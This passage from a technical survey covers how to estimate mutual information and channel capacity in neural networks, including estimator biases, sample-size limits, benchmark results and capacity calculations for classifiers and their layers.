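In a deterministic network with discrete activations, I(X;T) = H(T), so an estimate of H(T) is also an estimate of I(X;T). The estimate reaches its maximum, log₂ N, when each of the N test inputs produces a different activation pattern. With 10,000 test images, it cannot exceed 13.29 bits.

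A layer of 20 independent units, each on for half the images, has about a million equally likely patterns and an entropy of 20 bits. Among 10,000 images, only about 48 pairs would share a pattern, so the entropy estimate would be about 13.28 bits, nearly 7 bits too low.

The estimate is somewhat low well before it reaches the ceiling. With k equally likely patterns and N samples, where N is much larger than k, it falls short by about (k − 1)/(2N ln 2) bits on average. For ten fair binary units and 10,000 samples, that is a harmless 0.07 bits. Nothnagel and Geiger (2026), in *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks*, used a theoretical result to limit the number of units. When N is well below k²/(log₂ k)², the plug-in estimator does worse than the best possible estimator. By this rule, seven binary units, which have 128 patterns, need about 330 samples, eight need about 1,020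 and ten need about 10,500. A test set of 800 samples therefore allows seven units, and a test set of 10,000 allows about ten.

They checked the rule on simulated layers of 1 to 20 independent units, with 1,000 samples each. The estimates began to fall short at seven or eight units and then levelled off towards log₂ 1,000, or 9.97 bits.

The plug-in estimate of information about the label, I(T;Y), is instead too high on average. It equals Ĥ(T) + Ĥ(Y) − Ĥ(T,Y), and the last term is usually underestimated the most because there are more combinations of pattern and label than patterns alone. When every image has its own pattern, the estimate reaches the full entropy of the label, as with the ReLU regions. In a wide layer, the information plane therefore shows too little information about the input and too much about the label.

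### The 375 binary networks

Nothnagel and Geiger used these limits to revisit the dispute about compression. They trained 375 networks, three for each of 125 set-ups, whose hidden fully connected units could only be on or off. They used the 12-digit binary patterns from the original 2017 experiments, MNIST, FashionMNIST (pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). About 800 samples of the binary patterns were left for measurement, and each image collection had 10,000 test images. Most of the layers they measured had ten units or fewer, but two layers in the networks for the binary patterns had eight and ten units, too many for 800 samples.

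Many earlier results fail this standard. One study of binary networks measured layers of 20 units with 60,000 MNIST images, too few for a million possible patterns. Another rounded activations to 8 bits, and Nothnagel and Geiger calculated that a layer of just eight such units would need about 10³⁵ samples. The binary MNIST layers that Goldfeld and colleagues found to stay at 13.29 bits had also reached the ceiling.

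To measure compression, they took the highest estimate of I(X;T) during training, subtracted the average over the last 50 of 3,000 epochs, and divided by the highest estimate. Some compression appeared on every data set and in every set-up, and it was at least 25% in a large majority of cases. In one network for MNIST, the estimate for the last hidden layer ended only slightly above log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits, which suggests that the layer had mostly collapsed to one pattern per digit.

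This is better evidence for compression than the binned curves of 2017, because the information is finite and the samples are mostly sufficient. But it doesn't confirm the two-phase account. In the networks whose training Nothnagel and Geiger plotted, the information was highest in the first epoch, since random weights give random binary patterns that differ from image to image. Their measure also counts any fall from the peak as compression, even if the information is rising again when training ends. In one FashionMNIST network, the last hidden layer lost information and then regained it until it had as much as the layer before, which suggests that it was only relabelling that layer's patterns.

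The 2017 theory also predicts that networks with more compressed layers should do better on new data. This was tested by varying the weight decay, a penalty on large weights, and computing the rank correlation between the final information and accuracy on held-out data. A negative correlation means that more compressed layers went with higher accuracy. Of 19 correlations, 4 were significantly negative, 12 significantly positive and 3 not significant. They ranged from −0.76, for one MNIST architecture, to 0.86, for a FashionMNIST architecture with a narrow layer.

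Compression went with worse generalisation more often than with better. Nothnagel and Geiger suggest that a layer can lose information either by dropping irrelevant detail or by failing to learn the task. Accuracy can also rise and then fall as weight decay increases, so the sign of the correlation may depend on which weight decay values the experimenter tries. The networks were small, and the method does not scale to layers with hundreds of units, which are common in ordinary classifiers.

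### Distances to neighbours

With continuous activations there are no repeated patterns to count. The standard replacement is KSG, published by Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger in 2004, which uses distances between samples. Each sample is a pair (x, t), and the distance between two pairs is the larger of the distance between their inputs and the distance between their activations. For each sample, KSG finds the distance to the k-th nearest pair. It then counts how many samples have an input within that distance (n_x) and how many have activations within it (n_t). If X and T are independent, many samples will be close in one and far apart in the other. If they depend strongly on each other, samples with similar inputs also have similar activations, and both counts stay small. The estimate is

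Î(X;T) = ψ(N) + ψ(k) − average of [ψ(n_x + 1) + ψ(n_t + 1)],

where ψ is the digamma function, which is close to the natural logarithm for large numbers. The result is in nats, a unit based on natural logarithms, and one nat is 1.443 bits.

KSG also has a ceiling. The count is at least k − 1 for one variable and at least k for the other, so the estimate never exceeds ψ(N) − ψ(k + 1), which is 11.5 bits with 10,000 samples and k = 3.

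High dimensions are usually the bigger problem. Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman (2025) argue in *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* that an accurate estimate in d dimensions needs far more than (A/a)^d samples, where A is the range of each coordinate and a is the size of the details in the probability density. Even if the details are half as wide as the range, 20 dimensions require more than a million samples, and the 784 pixels of an MNIST image require more than 10²³⁵. With fewer samples, even the nearest neighbour is far away, and KSG averages over the detail in between. Abdelaleem and colleagues put the practical limit for such methods at about ten dimensions in total across both variables.

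Some newer methods try to split the problem into smaller ones. *Non-Parametric Mutual Information Estimation with Vine Copulas* (2026) replaces one density in d dimensions with d(d − 1)/2 densities of two variables each, which is still 130,816 densities for a layer of 512 activations.

### Lower bounds from a trained critic

Neural estimators turn the problem into a game of telling real pairs from shuffled ones. A real pair is an image with its own activations, and a shuffled pair is an image with the activations of another. A network called a critic gives each pair a score f(x,t). For any critic,

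I(X;T) ≥ average of f over real pairs − log₂ (average of 2^f over shuffled pairs).

The two sides are equal if the critic outputs log₂ [p(x,t)/(p(x)p(t))]. MINE (Belghazi et al., 2018) trains the critic to maximize the right-hand side.

A few very rare pairs with high scores can make up most of the average of 2^f, and a finite sample will probably contain none of them. The second term is then too small, which makes the estimate too high. The estimate can therefore exceed the true mutual information, even though the formula is a lower bound. Abdelaleem and colleagues saw this happen with SMILE, a version of MINE that limits the scores to make them more stable. When the true value was 8 bits, SMILE greatly overestimated it as the sample grew.

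InfoNCE, introduced by van den Oord and colleagues in 2018, gives steadier estimates. The critic receives the activations for one image along with K candidate images, and must pick the image that produced the activations. The estimate cannot exceed log₂ K bits, which it reaches when the critic always picks correctly. With a batch of 256 images, the maximum is 8 bits, and each additional bit requires doubling the batch size.

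Even below its ceiling, InfoNCE is too low. Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation*, proved that if the true value is I bits, the InfoNCE value is at most

I − log₂ [1 + (2^I − 1)/K].

For a true value of 2 bits, this gives 1.19 bits with 4 candidates and 1.93 with 64. For a true value of 8 bits and a batch of 256, it gives 7.0. This happens because a critic can pick the right candidate by comparing scores, without getting their absolute size right. Ryu and colleagues therefore added one more possible answer, that none of the candidates is correct. The critic then has to learn the probability ratio itself, and the estimate is the average logarithm of that ratio over real pairs. This version was the most accurate in their tests, but it is no longer a lower bound, because if the critic's ratio is too high, the estimate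 is too high as well.

### Why large lower bounds cannot be guaranteed

A better critic or a cleverer formula would not remove the ceiling. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, considered every method that takes N samples and returns a lower bound. They required only that the bound be correct with a probability of at least 99%, whatever the distribution. For any such method and any N of at least 50, the number it returns will, with a probability of at least 96%, be no larger than

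2 ln N + 5 nats.

For 10,000 samples this is 33.8 bits. To guarantee that a layer carries 1,000 bits, one would need about 10¹⁴⁹ samples.

Mutual information never exceeds entropy, so any lower bound on mutual information is also a lower bound on entropy, and the proof only needs to consider entropy. It starts with a distribution over an enormous number of outcomes and constructs a second distribution that is hard to tell apart from it in a sample of size N. The second distribution keeps the most common outcomes as they are and spreads the rest of the probability evenly over some multiple of N² outcomes. Each of these rare outcomes will almost certainly appear at most once in the sample, for the same reason that people in a small group rarely share a birthday. The two distributions therefore produce the same pattern of repeats, which is all a method can use without further assumptions. But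 the second distribution's entropy is only about 2 ln N plus a constant. A method that gives a valid lower bound for the second distribution has to return a number below that, and it will return the same number for the original.

The limit can be avoided by making assumptions about the distribution. Assuming that there are few possible outcomes makes entropy easier to estimate, but it also means the entropy cannot be large. A more useful assumption is that X and T depend on each other only through a few hidden quantities. Abdelaleem and colleagues generated pairs of 500-dimensional variables that shared 4 bits. When the shared information lay in 10 hidden dimensions, InfoNCE recovered it from a few hundred samples. When it was spread over 500, the estimate remained far below 4 bits even with about 100,000 samples. Information about a ten-way label probably lies in a few dimensions, but hundreds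 of bits of image detail retained by a wide layer may not.

### Upper bounds and differences of entropies

The limit of McAllester and Stratos does not apply to upper bounds. If the experimenter has added Gaussian noise of known variance to each activation, the mutual information is again the differential entropy of the noisy activations, h(T), minus that of the noise. To estimate h(T), the only unknown, the experimenter fits a model q(t) to the noisy activations and averages −log₂ q(t) over fresh samples. Apart from sampling error, this average is never below h(T), and it equals h(T) only if q matches the distribution of T exactly. Subtracting the entropy of the noise therefore gives an upper bound on I(X;T), which a better model tightens.

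CLUB (contrastive log-ratio upper bound) does not need the model of T. It averages log₂ p(t|x) over real pairs and subtracts the average over shuffled pairs. If p(t|x) is known, the result is never below I(X;T), but it can be far above it. For the earlier example of a Gaussian unit with a signal-to-noise ratio of 100, which carries 3.33 bits, the CLUB value in nats equals the signal-to-noise ratio, so the bound is 100 nats, or 144 bits. If a network has to learn p(t|x) from data, CLUB may not be an upper bound.

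When the noise is not known exactly, one can fit one model of T alone and another of T given X, then subtract the second model's entropy estimate from the first's. McAllester and Stratos proposed this difference of entropies as a practical alternative to lower bounds on mutual information. They compared it with other estimators on pairs of 128-dimensional Gaussian variables, in batches of 128.

| True value | MINE | InfoNCE | Difference of entropies |
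|---|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | 3.7 | 3.9 | 6.0 |
| 26.6 | 13.5 | 7.0 | 26.5 |
| 153.3 | 49.9 | 7.0 | 150.3 |

The comparison overstates every method's accuracy, because McAllester and Stratos chose the settings that brought each one closest to the known answer. The difference-of-entropies estimator also had the advantage of using a Gaussian model on Gaussian data, although a version with the wrong family of distributions did almost as well.

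Both entropy estimates are too high, and nothing ensures that the errors cancel, so the difference is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the mutual information. Adilova and colleagues, who used it to measure their dropout networks, call it a lower bound because they assume that the model of T given X is harder to fit and so has the larger error. There is reason to doubt this assumption, because their model of T treats the activations as independent. Suppose two units carry the same Gaussian signal, each with its own noise and a signal-to-noise ratio of 100. Together they carry 3.83 bits. If the model of T given X is exact but the model of T ignores the correlation between the units, the difference of entropies is 6.66 bits.

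Adilova and colleagues also tried MINE and CLUB on one of their image classifiers, a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. The difference of entropies converged best. CLUB converged fairly well and gave similar results apart from two outliers, and MINE hardly converged. They ruled out InfoNCE because batch size limits how high its estimates can go, and their own estimates were far above that limit. An estimator can converge to a wrong value, and nobody knows the true value for these networks.

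### Estimators trained in advance

All these neural methods train a new network for every layer measured. *Non-Parametric Mutual Information Estimation with Vine Copulas* lists long training and careful tuning among their main drawbacks. Pretrained estimators are trained only once. InfoNet, from 2024, is a network trained to predict the output of a MINE critic from a set of samples. In *MIST*, Gritsai, Richards and colleagues (2025) trained a network to predict the mutual information itself. They used 625,000 sample sets from synthetic distributions whose mutual information is known, each with 10 to 500 samples of 2 to 32 dimensions. A second version of MIST predicts quantiles, so it gives an interval as well as an estimate.

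On 300 to 500 new samples from families of distributions it had seen in training, MIST had a mean squared error of 0.28, compared with 27 for KSG, 32 for InfoNCE and 37 for InfoNet. MINE's error was 120,000 because it sometimes gives absurd values with so few samples. On unfamiliar families, MIST's error was 8.8, compared with 43 for KSG. This is still the best result, but it amounts to a typical error of about 3 on a scale from 0 to 40. More samples did not reduce this error, which was 8.0 with 10 to 100 samples.

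InfoNet was trained only on mixtures of Gaussians, which partly explains its poor results. MIST has a similar weakness when applied to hidden layers. Its training included no highly structured data such as images, and it cannot predict values outside the range it was trained on. Gritsai and colleagues recommend first reducing the data to fewer than 32 dimensions, which may discard some of the information one wants to measure. MIST's intervals are also less reliable on families it was not trained on, where the true value was above the upper limit in 27.5% of cases, compared with 4.3% for families it was trained on. The error tends to be larger the further a data set lies from the training data in the network's internal representation, so this distance can serve as a warning sign.

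### Errors on images with a known answer

To test estimators on real images, researchers need pairs of images that share a known amount of information. A common method is to draw a class at random and pick two images of that class independently. If there are ten equally likely classes and each image determines its class, the pair shares exactly log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 bits.

Foresti, Franzese and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation*, used this method on MNIST and CIFAR-10, first reducing each CIFAR-10 image to 16 or 512 numbers with a trained network. In another test on MNIST, the pairs shared information through their brightness. The table gives the errors in bits. MINDE is an estimator built on diffusion models, which many image generators also use.

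| Estimator | MNIST pixels, same class (true value 3.3) | MNIST pixels, brightness (true value 7.2) | CIFAR-10, 16 numbers per image (true value 3.3) | CIFAR-10, 512 numbers per image (true value 3.3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KSG | too slow | too slow | 0.00 | too slow |
| MINE | 0.58 | 3.32 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| InfoNCE | too slow | too slow | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| MINDE | 0.74 | 1.34 | 0.17 | unstable |

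The critic-based estimators failed completely on uncompressed CIFAR-10 images. Foresti and colleagues conclude that there is "no universal winner" and recommend compressing the data before estimating, even for neural methods. KSG's perfect score in 16 dimensions shows how much compression helps, but also how easy the problem had become, because the images of each class already formed well-separated groups.

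Other image benchmarks also use small amounts of information. *Multimodal Datasets with Controllable Mutual Information* (2025) contains ten sets of 10,000 artificial image pairs, with true mutual information between 0.03 and 1.39. The estimates from all the methods tested rose with the true value. *Discrete Bridges for Mutual Information Estimation* (2026) uses black-and-white images of rectangles, each image 32 pixels wide, with true values from 1 to 8. A new estimator for discrete data followed the true values on these images, while its competitors failed.

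A noisy hidden layer may carry hundreds of bits, and the evidence on how accurate estimators are at that scale comes from synthetic data. In one test by Foresti and colleagues, the true mutual information was 128 nats, or 185 bits, spread over 64 dimensions. MINDE estimated about 144 bits when the data were Gaussian, but only about 72 after the researchers converted each coordinate to a uniform distribution, a one-to-one change that preserves mutual information. Two layers with the same information could therefore get very different estimates just because their activations have different distributions.

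### Checks that expose a bad estimate

The true mutual information for a real layer is unknown, but shuffling the activations among the inputs and rerunning the whole estimation should give zero. McAllester and Stratos ran this check on text. Their difference-of-entropies estimator gave 120.3 bits for pairs of related news articles and −2.4 for shuffled pairs, and 54.7 bits for sentences and their translations and −2.6 for shuffled ones. Mutual information cannot be negative, so the method was off by two or three bits. That error is small for an estimate of 120 bits but too large for measuring the 3.32 bits in a ten-way label.

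Shuffling also shows when a layer is too wide for a plug-in estimate of I(T;Y). If every image has its own pattern, the estimate is 3.32 bits both before and after shuffling.

The data processing inequality provides a second test. In a network without skip connections, the estimate of I(X;T) should not rise from one layer to the next. One can run the same test on any data by adding more and more noise to a copy of the input and checking that the estimates fall. MIST failed a test of this kind, and its estimate did not double when given two independent copies of the same data.

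In a deterministic network with discrete activations, every hidden layer must carry at least H(Ŷ) bits about the input, where H(Ŷ) is the entropy of the predicted labels. Counting those labels gives an exact lower bound to check estimates against. With 1,000 equally common labels the bound is 9.97 bits, so an InfoNCE estimate with a batch of 256, which cannot exceed 8 bits, must fail the check. But if the estimator has reached its ceiling in every layer, its estimates still satisfy the data processing inequality, because they are all equal.

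This is why one should also vary the number of samples. For the layer of 20 fair units, the plug-in estimate is about 12.28 bits with 5,000 images, 13.28 with 10,000 and 14.27 with 20,000. An estimate that grows by about one bit with each doubling depends on the size of the test set rather than on the layer.

Abdelaleem and colleagues built a full procedure around this check. They split the data into n equal parts, for each n from one to ten, and estimate the information from each part. They stop training when the estimate on held-out data peaks, and take the value on the training data at that point. They also enlarge the critic until the estimates stop rising. If the average estimate changes linearly with the number of parts, they extrapolate to zero parts, which corresponds to unlimited data, and report that value with an interval. Otherwise, they report that the estimation failed.

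With 16,384 pairs of noisy MNIST digits, the procedure estimated the mutual information at 3.13 ± 0.12 bits; the true value was 3.32 bits. On noisy CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 images, estimates were still rising at about 100,000 samples when the critic was trained from scratch, but they levelled off quickly with a pretrained image network in front of the critic.

An estimate that no longer changes with the number of samples may still be capped by something else. For example, InfoNCE with a batch size of 256 stays below 8 bits however many images one collects, so one has to vary the batch size too.

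## Computing the channel capacity of a classifier and its layers

Mutual information is hard to estimate because it depends on the input distribution, and a test set is only a sample from that distribution. Channel capacity avoids this problem because it is the largest mutual information over all allowed input distributions. One can sometimes calculate it from a few facts about the classifier, without any images.

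The capacity of a network depends on where the channel starts and ends. The term can refer to at least three channels, which run from the input to the predicted label, from the true class to the predicted class, or from one layer to the next. For a classifier with 1,000 labels, 90% accuracy and a hidden layer of 512 activations stored at 8 bits each, the capacity could be 9.97 bits from input to label, 8.50 bits from true class to predicted class (if its errors are spread evenly), and as much as 4,096 bits into the hidden layer.

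### From the input to the predicted label

For a deterministic classifier, I(X;Ŷ) = H(Ŷ), which is largest when all the labels are equally common. To make them so, pick one image for each label and present these images equally often. The capacity is therefore

C = log₂ k,

where k is the number of labels the classifier can output.

Nothing else about the classifier affects its capacity. A network with random weights has the same capacity as a nearly perfect one, as long as both can output all 1,000 labels.

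The only unknown is k, and a test set gives a lower limit on it. If the classifier outputs 950 of its 1,000 labels at least once on the test set, its capacity is between log₂ 950 and log₂ 1,000, or 9.89 and 9.97 bits. The formula changes only if the classifier picks its label at random according to its scores. The capacity is then lower, unless each label has an input for which the classifier almost always chooses it.

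### From the true class to the predicted class

The channel from the true class Y to the predicted class depends on accuracy. Its noise comes from the variety of images within each class. Even a deterministic classifier may recognise one photograph of a dog and mistake another for a cat, so the class "dog" leads to different predicted labels with different probabilities.

The confusion matrix lists these probabilities. Each row gives the share of one true class's test images that received each label. The capacity is the largest I(Y;Ŷ) that any mix of classes can give while the rows stay fixed. This assumes that the images within each class stay the same. Harder photographs of dogs would change the row for dogs, and therefore the capacity.

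The calculation is simple if every class has the same error rate e and the errors are spread evenly over the other classes. An equal mix of classes is then the best one, and

C = log₂ k − h(e) − e log₂(k − 1).

Here h(e) is the uncertainty about whether the prediction is right, and the last term is the uncertainty about which other class is correct if it is wrong. At 90% accuracy, the capacity is 0.531 bits for two classes and 2.54 bits for ten. A perfect classifier has a capacity of log₂ k bits.

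Real errors are rarely spread evenly across classes. Suppose a classifier with ten classes is right half the time. If its errors are spread evenly over the nine other classes, its capacity is 0.74 bits. But if the classes form five pairs and it only confuses the two members of a pair, its capacity is 2.32 bits, because each prediction still identifies the pair.

By Fano's inequality, the formula for evenly spread errors gives a lower bound on the mutual information between true and predicted class. The bound holds for any classifier with error rate e on equally common classes, whatever its pattern of errors. *Estimating mutual information in high dimensions via classification error* (2016) warns that such bounds can vastly underestimate the true value.

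### The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm

For an uneven confusion matrix, the best mix of classes usually has to be found numerically. The standard method is the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, which starts from any mix that includes every class and improves it step by step:

1. Compute how often each label comes out under the current mix.
2. For each class y, compute the divergence of its row from these overall frequencies, D(y) = Σ P(ŷ|y) log₂ [P(ŷ|y)/P(ŷ)].
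3. Multiply the share of each class by 2 to the power D(y), then rescale the shares so that they add up to 1.
4. Repeat from step 1.

A class with a large divergence produces labels that stand out from the rest, so the algorithm makes it more common.

Suppose a classifier labels every cat correctly but calls half of all dogs cats. With equal numbers of cats and dogs, it outputs "cat" 75% of the time and "dog" 25%. The divergence for cats is log₂(1/0.75) = 0.415 bits. For dogs it is ½ log₂(0.5/0.75) + ½ log₂(0.5/0.25) = 0.208 bits. Multiplying each class's share by 2 raised to its divergence gives 0.5 × 1.333 = 0.667 for cats and 0.5 × 1.155 = 0.577 for dogs, which rescale to 53.6% and 46.4%. Further updates give the following values.

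| Updates | Share of dogs | Divergence for cats | Divergence for dogs | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 0.415 | 0.208 | 0.311 |
| 1 | 46.4% | 0.381 | 0.244 | 0.317 |
| 2 | 44.1% | 0.359 | 0.271 | 0.320 |
| 3 | 42.6% | 0.345 | 0.289 | 0.321 |
| Limit | 40.0% | 0.322 | 0.322 | 0.322 |

The capacity is 0.322 bits, slightly more than the 0.311 bits for equally common classes. For a classifier with 75% accuracy on equally common classes, the formula that assumes errors are evenly spread would have given only 0.189 bits.

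The mutual information at each step is the average of the divergences, weighted by the shares. The capacity lies between this average and the largest divergence, so one can stop when the two are close enough. In the example, the gap drops below 0.001 bits after ten updates. *Improved Capacity Upper Bounds for the Deletion Channel* (2026) cites a general guarantee that the number of updates needed to get within *a* bits of the capacity grows at most in proportion to 1/*a*. Fasoulakis (2024), in *Revisit the Arimoto-Blahut algorithm*, proved that the algorithm reaches any small fixed tolerance faster than that, with an error that shrinks exponentially.

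The best mix is harder to compute accurately than the capacity. After three updates, the mutual information is within 0.001 bits of its limit, but the share of dogs is still 2.6 percentage points too high. *Algorithmic Computability and Approximability of Capacity-Achieving Input Distributions* (2022) proves that no computable stopping rule can guarantee, for every channel, that the mix is close to an optimal one. So the computed capacity is reliable, but a claim about which classes a classifier is "best suited" to transmit may not be.

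The algorithm also needs a table with a row for every possible input. That is easy for 1,000 classes, but 224 by 224 colour images would need 2 to the power 1,204,224 rows, so the method can't be applied directly to a channel that starts from the image.

### Capacity in speech decoding

Researchers who decode speech from brain recordings use the capacity of the channel from true class to predicted class to compare studies with different numbers of classes. In *Deep learning as a tool for neural data analysis*, Livezey, Bouchard and Chang (2018) worked with four epilepsy patients with electrodes on the surface of their brains. The patients read aloud syllables made of one of 19 consonants and one of three vowels, and a neural network predicted each syllable from the recording.

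The published version of *Deep learning as a tool for neural data analysis* gives two capacities for each task. One assumes that errors are evenly spread, because earlier studies reported only their accuracy. The other uses the full confusion matrix. These results are for the patient with the highest accuracy.

| Task and method | Accuracy | Capacity with evenly spread errors | Capacity from the confusion matrix |
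|---|---|---|---|
| 57 syllables, deep network | 55.1% | 2.25 bits | 3.92 bits |
| 57 syllables, logistic regression | 44.6% | 1.63 bits | 3.49 bits |
| 19 consonants, deep network | 59.0% | 1.60 bits | 2.42 bits |
| 3 vowels, deep network | 85.9% | 1.19 bits | 0.87 bits |

For syllables and consonants, the confusion matrix gives a much higher capacity, partly because the network mostly confused syllables formed with the same part of the mouth, such as the lips or the back of the tongue. Even a wrong prediction therefore narrowed down the correct syllable.

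Another reason may be the small sample. Livezey and colleagues list 2,572 usable trials for this patient, but a confusion matrix for 57 syllables has 3,249 cells. Even if the predictions were unrelated to the syllables, a table this sparse would show about 1 bit of mutual information by chance. This bias should be smaller when most trials fall in a few cells, but it probably still accounts for some of the 3.92 bits. Shuffling the predictions and recomputing the capacity would give a rough estimate of how much.

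The 1.19 bits for vowels looks like a mistake. The formula gives 0.86 bits for three classes and 85.9% accuracy, which is close to the 0.87 bits from the confusion matrix.

The mutual information between the true and predicted syllable is also a lower bound on how much information the recordings contain about the syllable, by the data processing inequality. A better decoder can raise this bound. The capacity is a lower bound only on how much information the recordings could convey with the best mix of syllables, which may differ from the mix the patients read.

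### From one layer to the next

For a single layer, the channel's input is the previous layer's activations, and its output is the layer's own activations. If the layer is deterministic and its activations take a limited number of values, its capacity is the logarithm of the number of different activation patterns it can produce. Counting these patterns is rarely feasible, but the capacity can't exceed the number of bits used to store the activations, which gives the limit of 4,096 bits.

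If each layer in a chain receives input only from the layer before it, the smallest of these limits applies to the whole chain. *A Practical Approach to Sizing Neural Networks* (2018) uses this rule to estimate how many training labels a network can memorise.

A chain of layers can have a lower capacity than any of its layers. Suppose one layer passes on only the first of two coin flips and sets the second to 0, and the next layer reads only the second. Each layer has a capacity of 1 bit, but the two together transmit nothing. Noise also accumulates. A binary symmetric channel that flips a tenth of its bits has a capacity of 0.531 bits, but two of them in a row flip 18% and have a capacity of 0.32 bits.

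Adding up the layers makes even less sense as a capacity. *How Wide and How Deep?* (2025) defines an "effective channel capacity" for graph neural networks, which process data made of nodes and links, as a sum of one term per layer. The sum may be useful for choosing a network's width and depth, but it can keep growing as layers are added, even though adding layers to a chain cannot increase the information that gets through it. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, a proper capacity bound for several layers is still missing. Such a bound would have to account for how each layer transforms its input and how the layers depend on one another, neither of which is captured by the sum of their widths.

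### Noise and a limit on the weights

With continuous activations, capacity is finite only if there is noise and the signal's power is limited, as in the Gaussian channel formula. In a network, the weights determine this power, so one can limit the weights instead.

Foggo and Yu (2020), in *On the Maximum Mutual Information Capacity of Neural Architectures*, did this but reversed the maximisation. They fixed the input distribution and chose the weights that maximised the information a layer carries about the inputs, rather than fixing the channel and varying the input distribution. Their basic case is a linear layer with Gaussian inputs, noise of variance σ² on every unit, and an upper limit F on the sum of the squared weights.

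The inputs vary more in some directions than in others. Let λ₁, λ₂ and so on be the variances along the independent directions, from largest to smallest. The layer's budget F has to be divided among these directions, and the solution is known as water-filling. It works like pouring F units of water into a tank whose floor has height σ²/λᵢ under direction i. The depth of the water above each part of the floor is that direction's share of the budget, and a direction whose floor stays dry gets nothing. If the water level is μ, each submerged direction carries ½ log₂(μλᵢ/σ²) bits.

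For example, suppose the inputs have two directions with variances 4 and 1, and the noise variance is 1. The floor heights are then 0.25 and 1. With a budget of 2, the water level is 1.625, so the stronger direction gets 1.375 and the weaker one gets 0.625. They carry 1.35 and 0.35 bits, for a total of 1.70. With a budget of 0.5, the weaker direction gets nothing and the layer carries 0.79 bits.

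A layer can use no more directions than it has units. With only one unit, the layer in the example would put the whole budget of 2 into the stronger direction and carry 1.58 bits, so the second unit adds only 0.12 bits. For a convolutional layer, which applies the same small filters at every position, Foggo and Yu multiply the result for one patch of the image by the number of patches. This assumes that the patches don't overlap and are independent, which is not true of photographs.

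Foggo and Yu concluded that the narrowest layer has the most influence on how much information a fully connected network can carry. They proposed using this maximum to design networks. A designer who has estimated how much information the task requires could choose a width that allows about that much.

### Capacity from the spectrum of activations

The calculations so far use the layer's design. One can also use the activations of a trained network on a set of test images. Their covariance matrix records how much each activation varies and how strongly each pair varies together. Its eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂ and so on, called the spectrum, are the variances along independent directions. If noise of variance σ² is added to every activation, the information is

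I = ½ Σ log₂(1 + λᵢ/σ²).

In *Scaling Laws and Tradeoffs in Recurrent Networks of Expressive Neurons*, Spieler, Martius and Levina (2026) derive this formula for a layer with Gaussian signals and noise. If the signals are not Gaussian, the formula gives an upper bound, because a Gaussian has the largest entropy for a given covariance. They also point out that the formula doesn't give the capacity in Shannon's sense, because it uses the spectrum the data produce rather than the best possible one.

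The number of bits depends heavily on the shape of the spectrum. For 512 activations with an average variance of 15 and noise of variance 1, the formula gives 1,024 bits if all the eigenvalues are equal, about 731 if the i-th eigenvalue is proportional to 1/i, and about 144 if it is proportional to 1/i². The total variance is the same in all three cases. In the last case, most of it is in a few directions, and increasing the variance in a direction where it is already high adds few bits.

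The noise is again the weak point. Spieler and colleagues use it to represent the part of a unit's output that is unrelated to the task. They assumed that it shrinks as units become more complex, and did not measure it directly. After they fitted eight parameters to the results, their formula reproduced the general pattern of how performance changes with the number and complexity of units. This supports the formula as a model of these trade-offs, but not as a count of the bits in any particular layer.

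### Three proposals for measuring networks by capacity

Zhouyin and Liu (2021), in *Understanding Neural Networks with Logarithm Determinant Entropy Estimator*, introduced Layer Transmission Capacity to find out which layers cause the compression seen in the information plane. A fall in I(X;T) at the fifth layer may be due to any of the first five, so they measured the mutual information between each layer's own input and output. They begin with Shannon's definition of capacity, but they compute the mutual information from the activations that the data produce, without maximising over inputs, so the result is not a capacity despite its name.

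They estimated each entropy as ½ log det(I + βΣ), where I is the identity matrix, Σ is the covariance matrix and β is a scaling factor. This is the spectrum formula with a noise variance of 1/β. They added the entropies of the layer's input and output, then subtracted the joint entropy of the two.

In fully connected networks with three, five and seven layers, trained on CIFAR-10, Layer Transmission Capacity fell during training in the first layer and sometimes in the second, but rose in most later layers. Zhouyin and Liu concluded that the first layer causes most of the compression, and that later layers appear to compress only because they receive less information. When Zhouyin and Liu froze the first layer's weights, the second layer began to compress instead. When they froze both layers' weights, the compression disappeared and accuracy hardly improved with training.

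These results are suggestive, but the estimator uses only covariances and so misses nonlinear relationships. If an activation is symmetric around zero and the layer outputs its absolute value, the covariance is zero and so is the estimate, although the input completely determines the output. A fall in the estimate may therefore mean that the layer has become less linear. The scaling factor also depends on the layer's width. Under Zhouyin and Liu's rule, the noise variance is about a hundred times smaller for a layer with 3,072 inputs and 1,024 units than for one with 20 inputs and 20 units. One can therefore compare estimates for the same layer at different stages of training, but not estimates for a wide layer and a narrow one.

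In *Channel Capacity of Neural Networks*, Ye and Lin (2021) proposed measuring a network's complexity by its capacity, the maximum information that its output retains about its input. This measure distinguishes between networks only if the output is continuous, because the capacity from input to label is log₂ k for every network with k labels. For linear models, they related capacity to the size of the weights through the singular values of the weight matrix, which are the factors by which the matrix stretches its input in different directions.

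Under the spectrum formula, the sum of a matrix's squared weights is related to the number of bits it carries but doesn't determine it. Suppose the inputs and the noise both have a variance of 1 in every direction. A matrix with two singular values of 1 has squared weights that add up to 2, and it carries 1 bit. A matrix with a single singular value of √2 has the same sum but carries only 0.79 bits.

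Ye and Lin found that limiting capacity during training improved image classifiers' performance on new images more than other information-theoretic penalties did. So capacity can help control overfitting, but this is separate from whether people can understand the network.

Marshall and Kirchner (2024), in *Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory*, asked how much of a layer's capacity goes into redundancy, which protects information from noise such as dropout. If each of ten layers randomly switches off 20% of its units and the network has no redundancy, only 0.8¹⁰, or 11%, of the capacity is left. With a good error-correcting code, the network could keep 80% through all ten layers. They trained a deep network to preserve its input under dropout and found that the information did not decay exponentially, which suggests that the network had learned some kind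 of error correction. But they measured the information with MINE, whose estimates can be unreliable.

They also calculated the minimum number of hidden units needed to encode inputs that are mostly zero. If 90% of the input numbers are zero and each of the others takes 16 bits, an optimal code needs about 13 hidden units for every 100 input numbers. This minimum matched earlier experiments with small networks fairly well, although some of those networks had learned less efficient codes.

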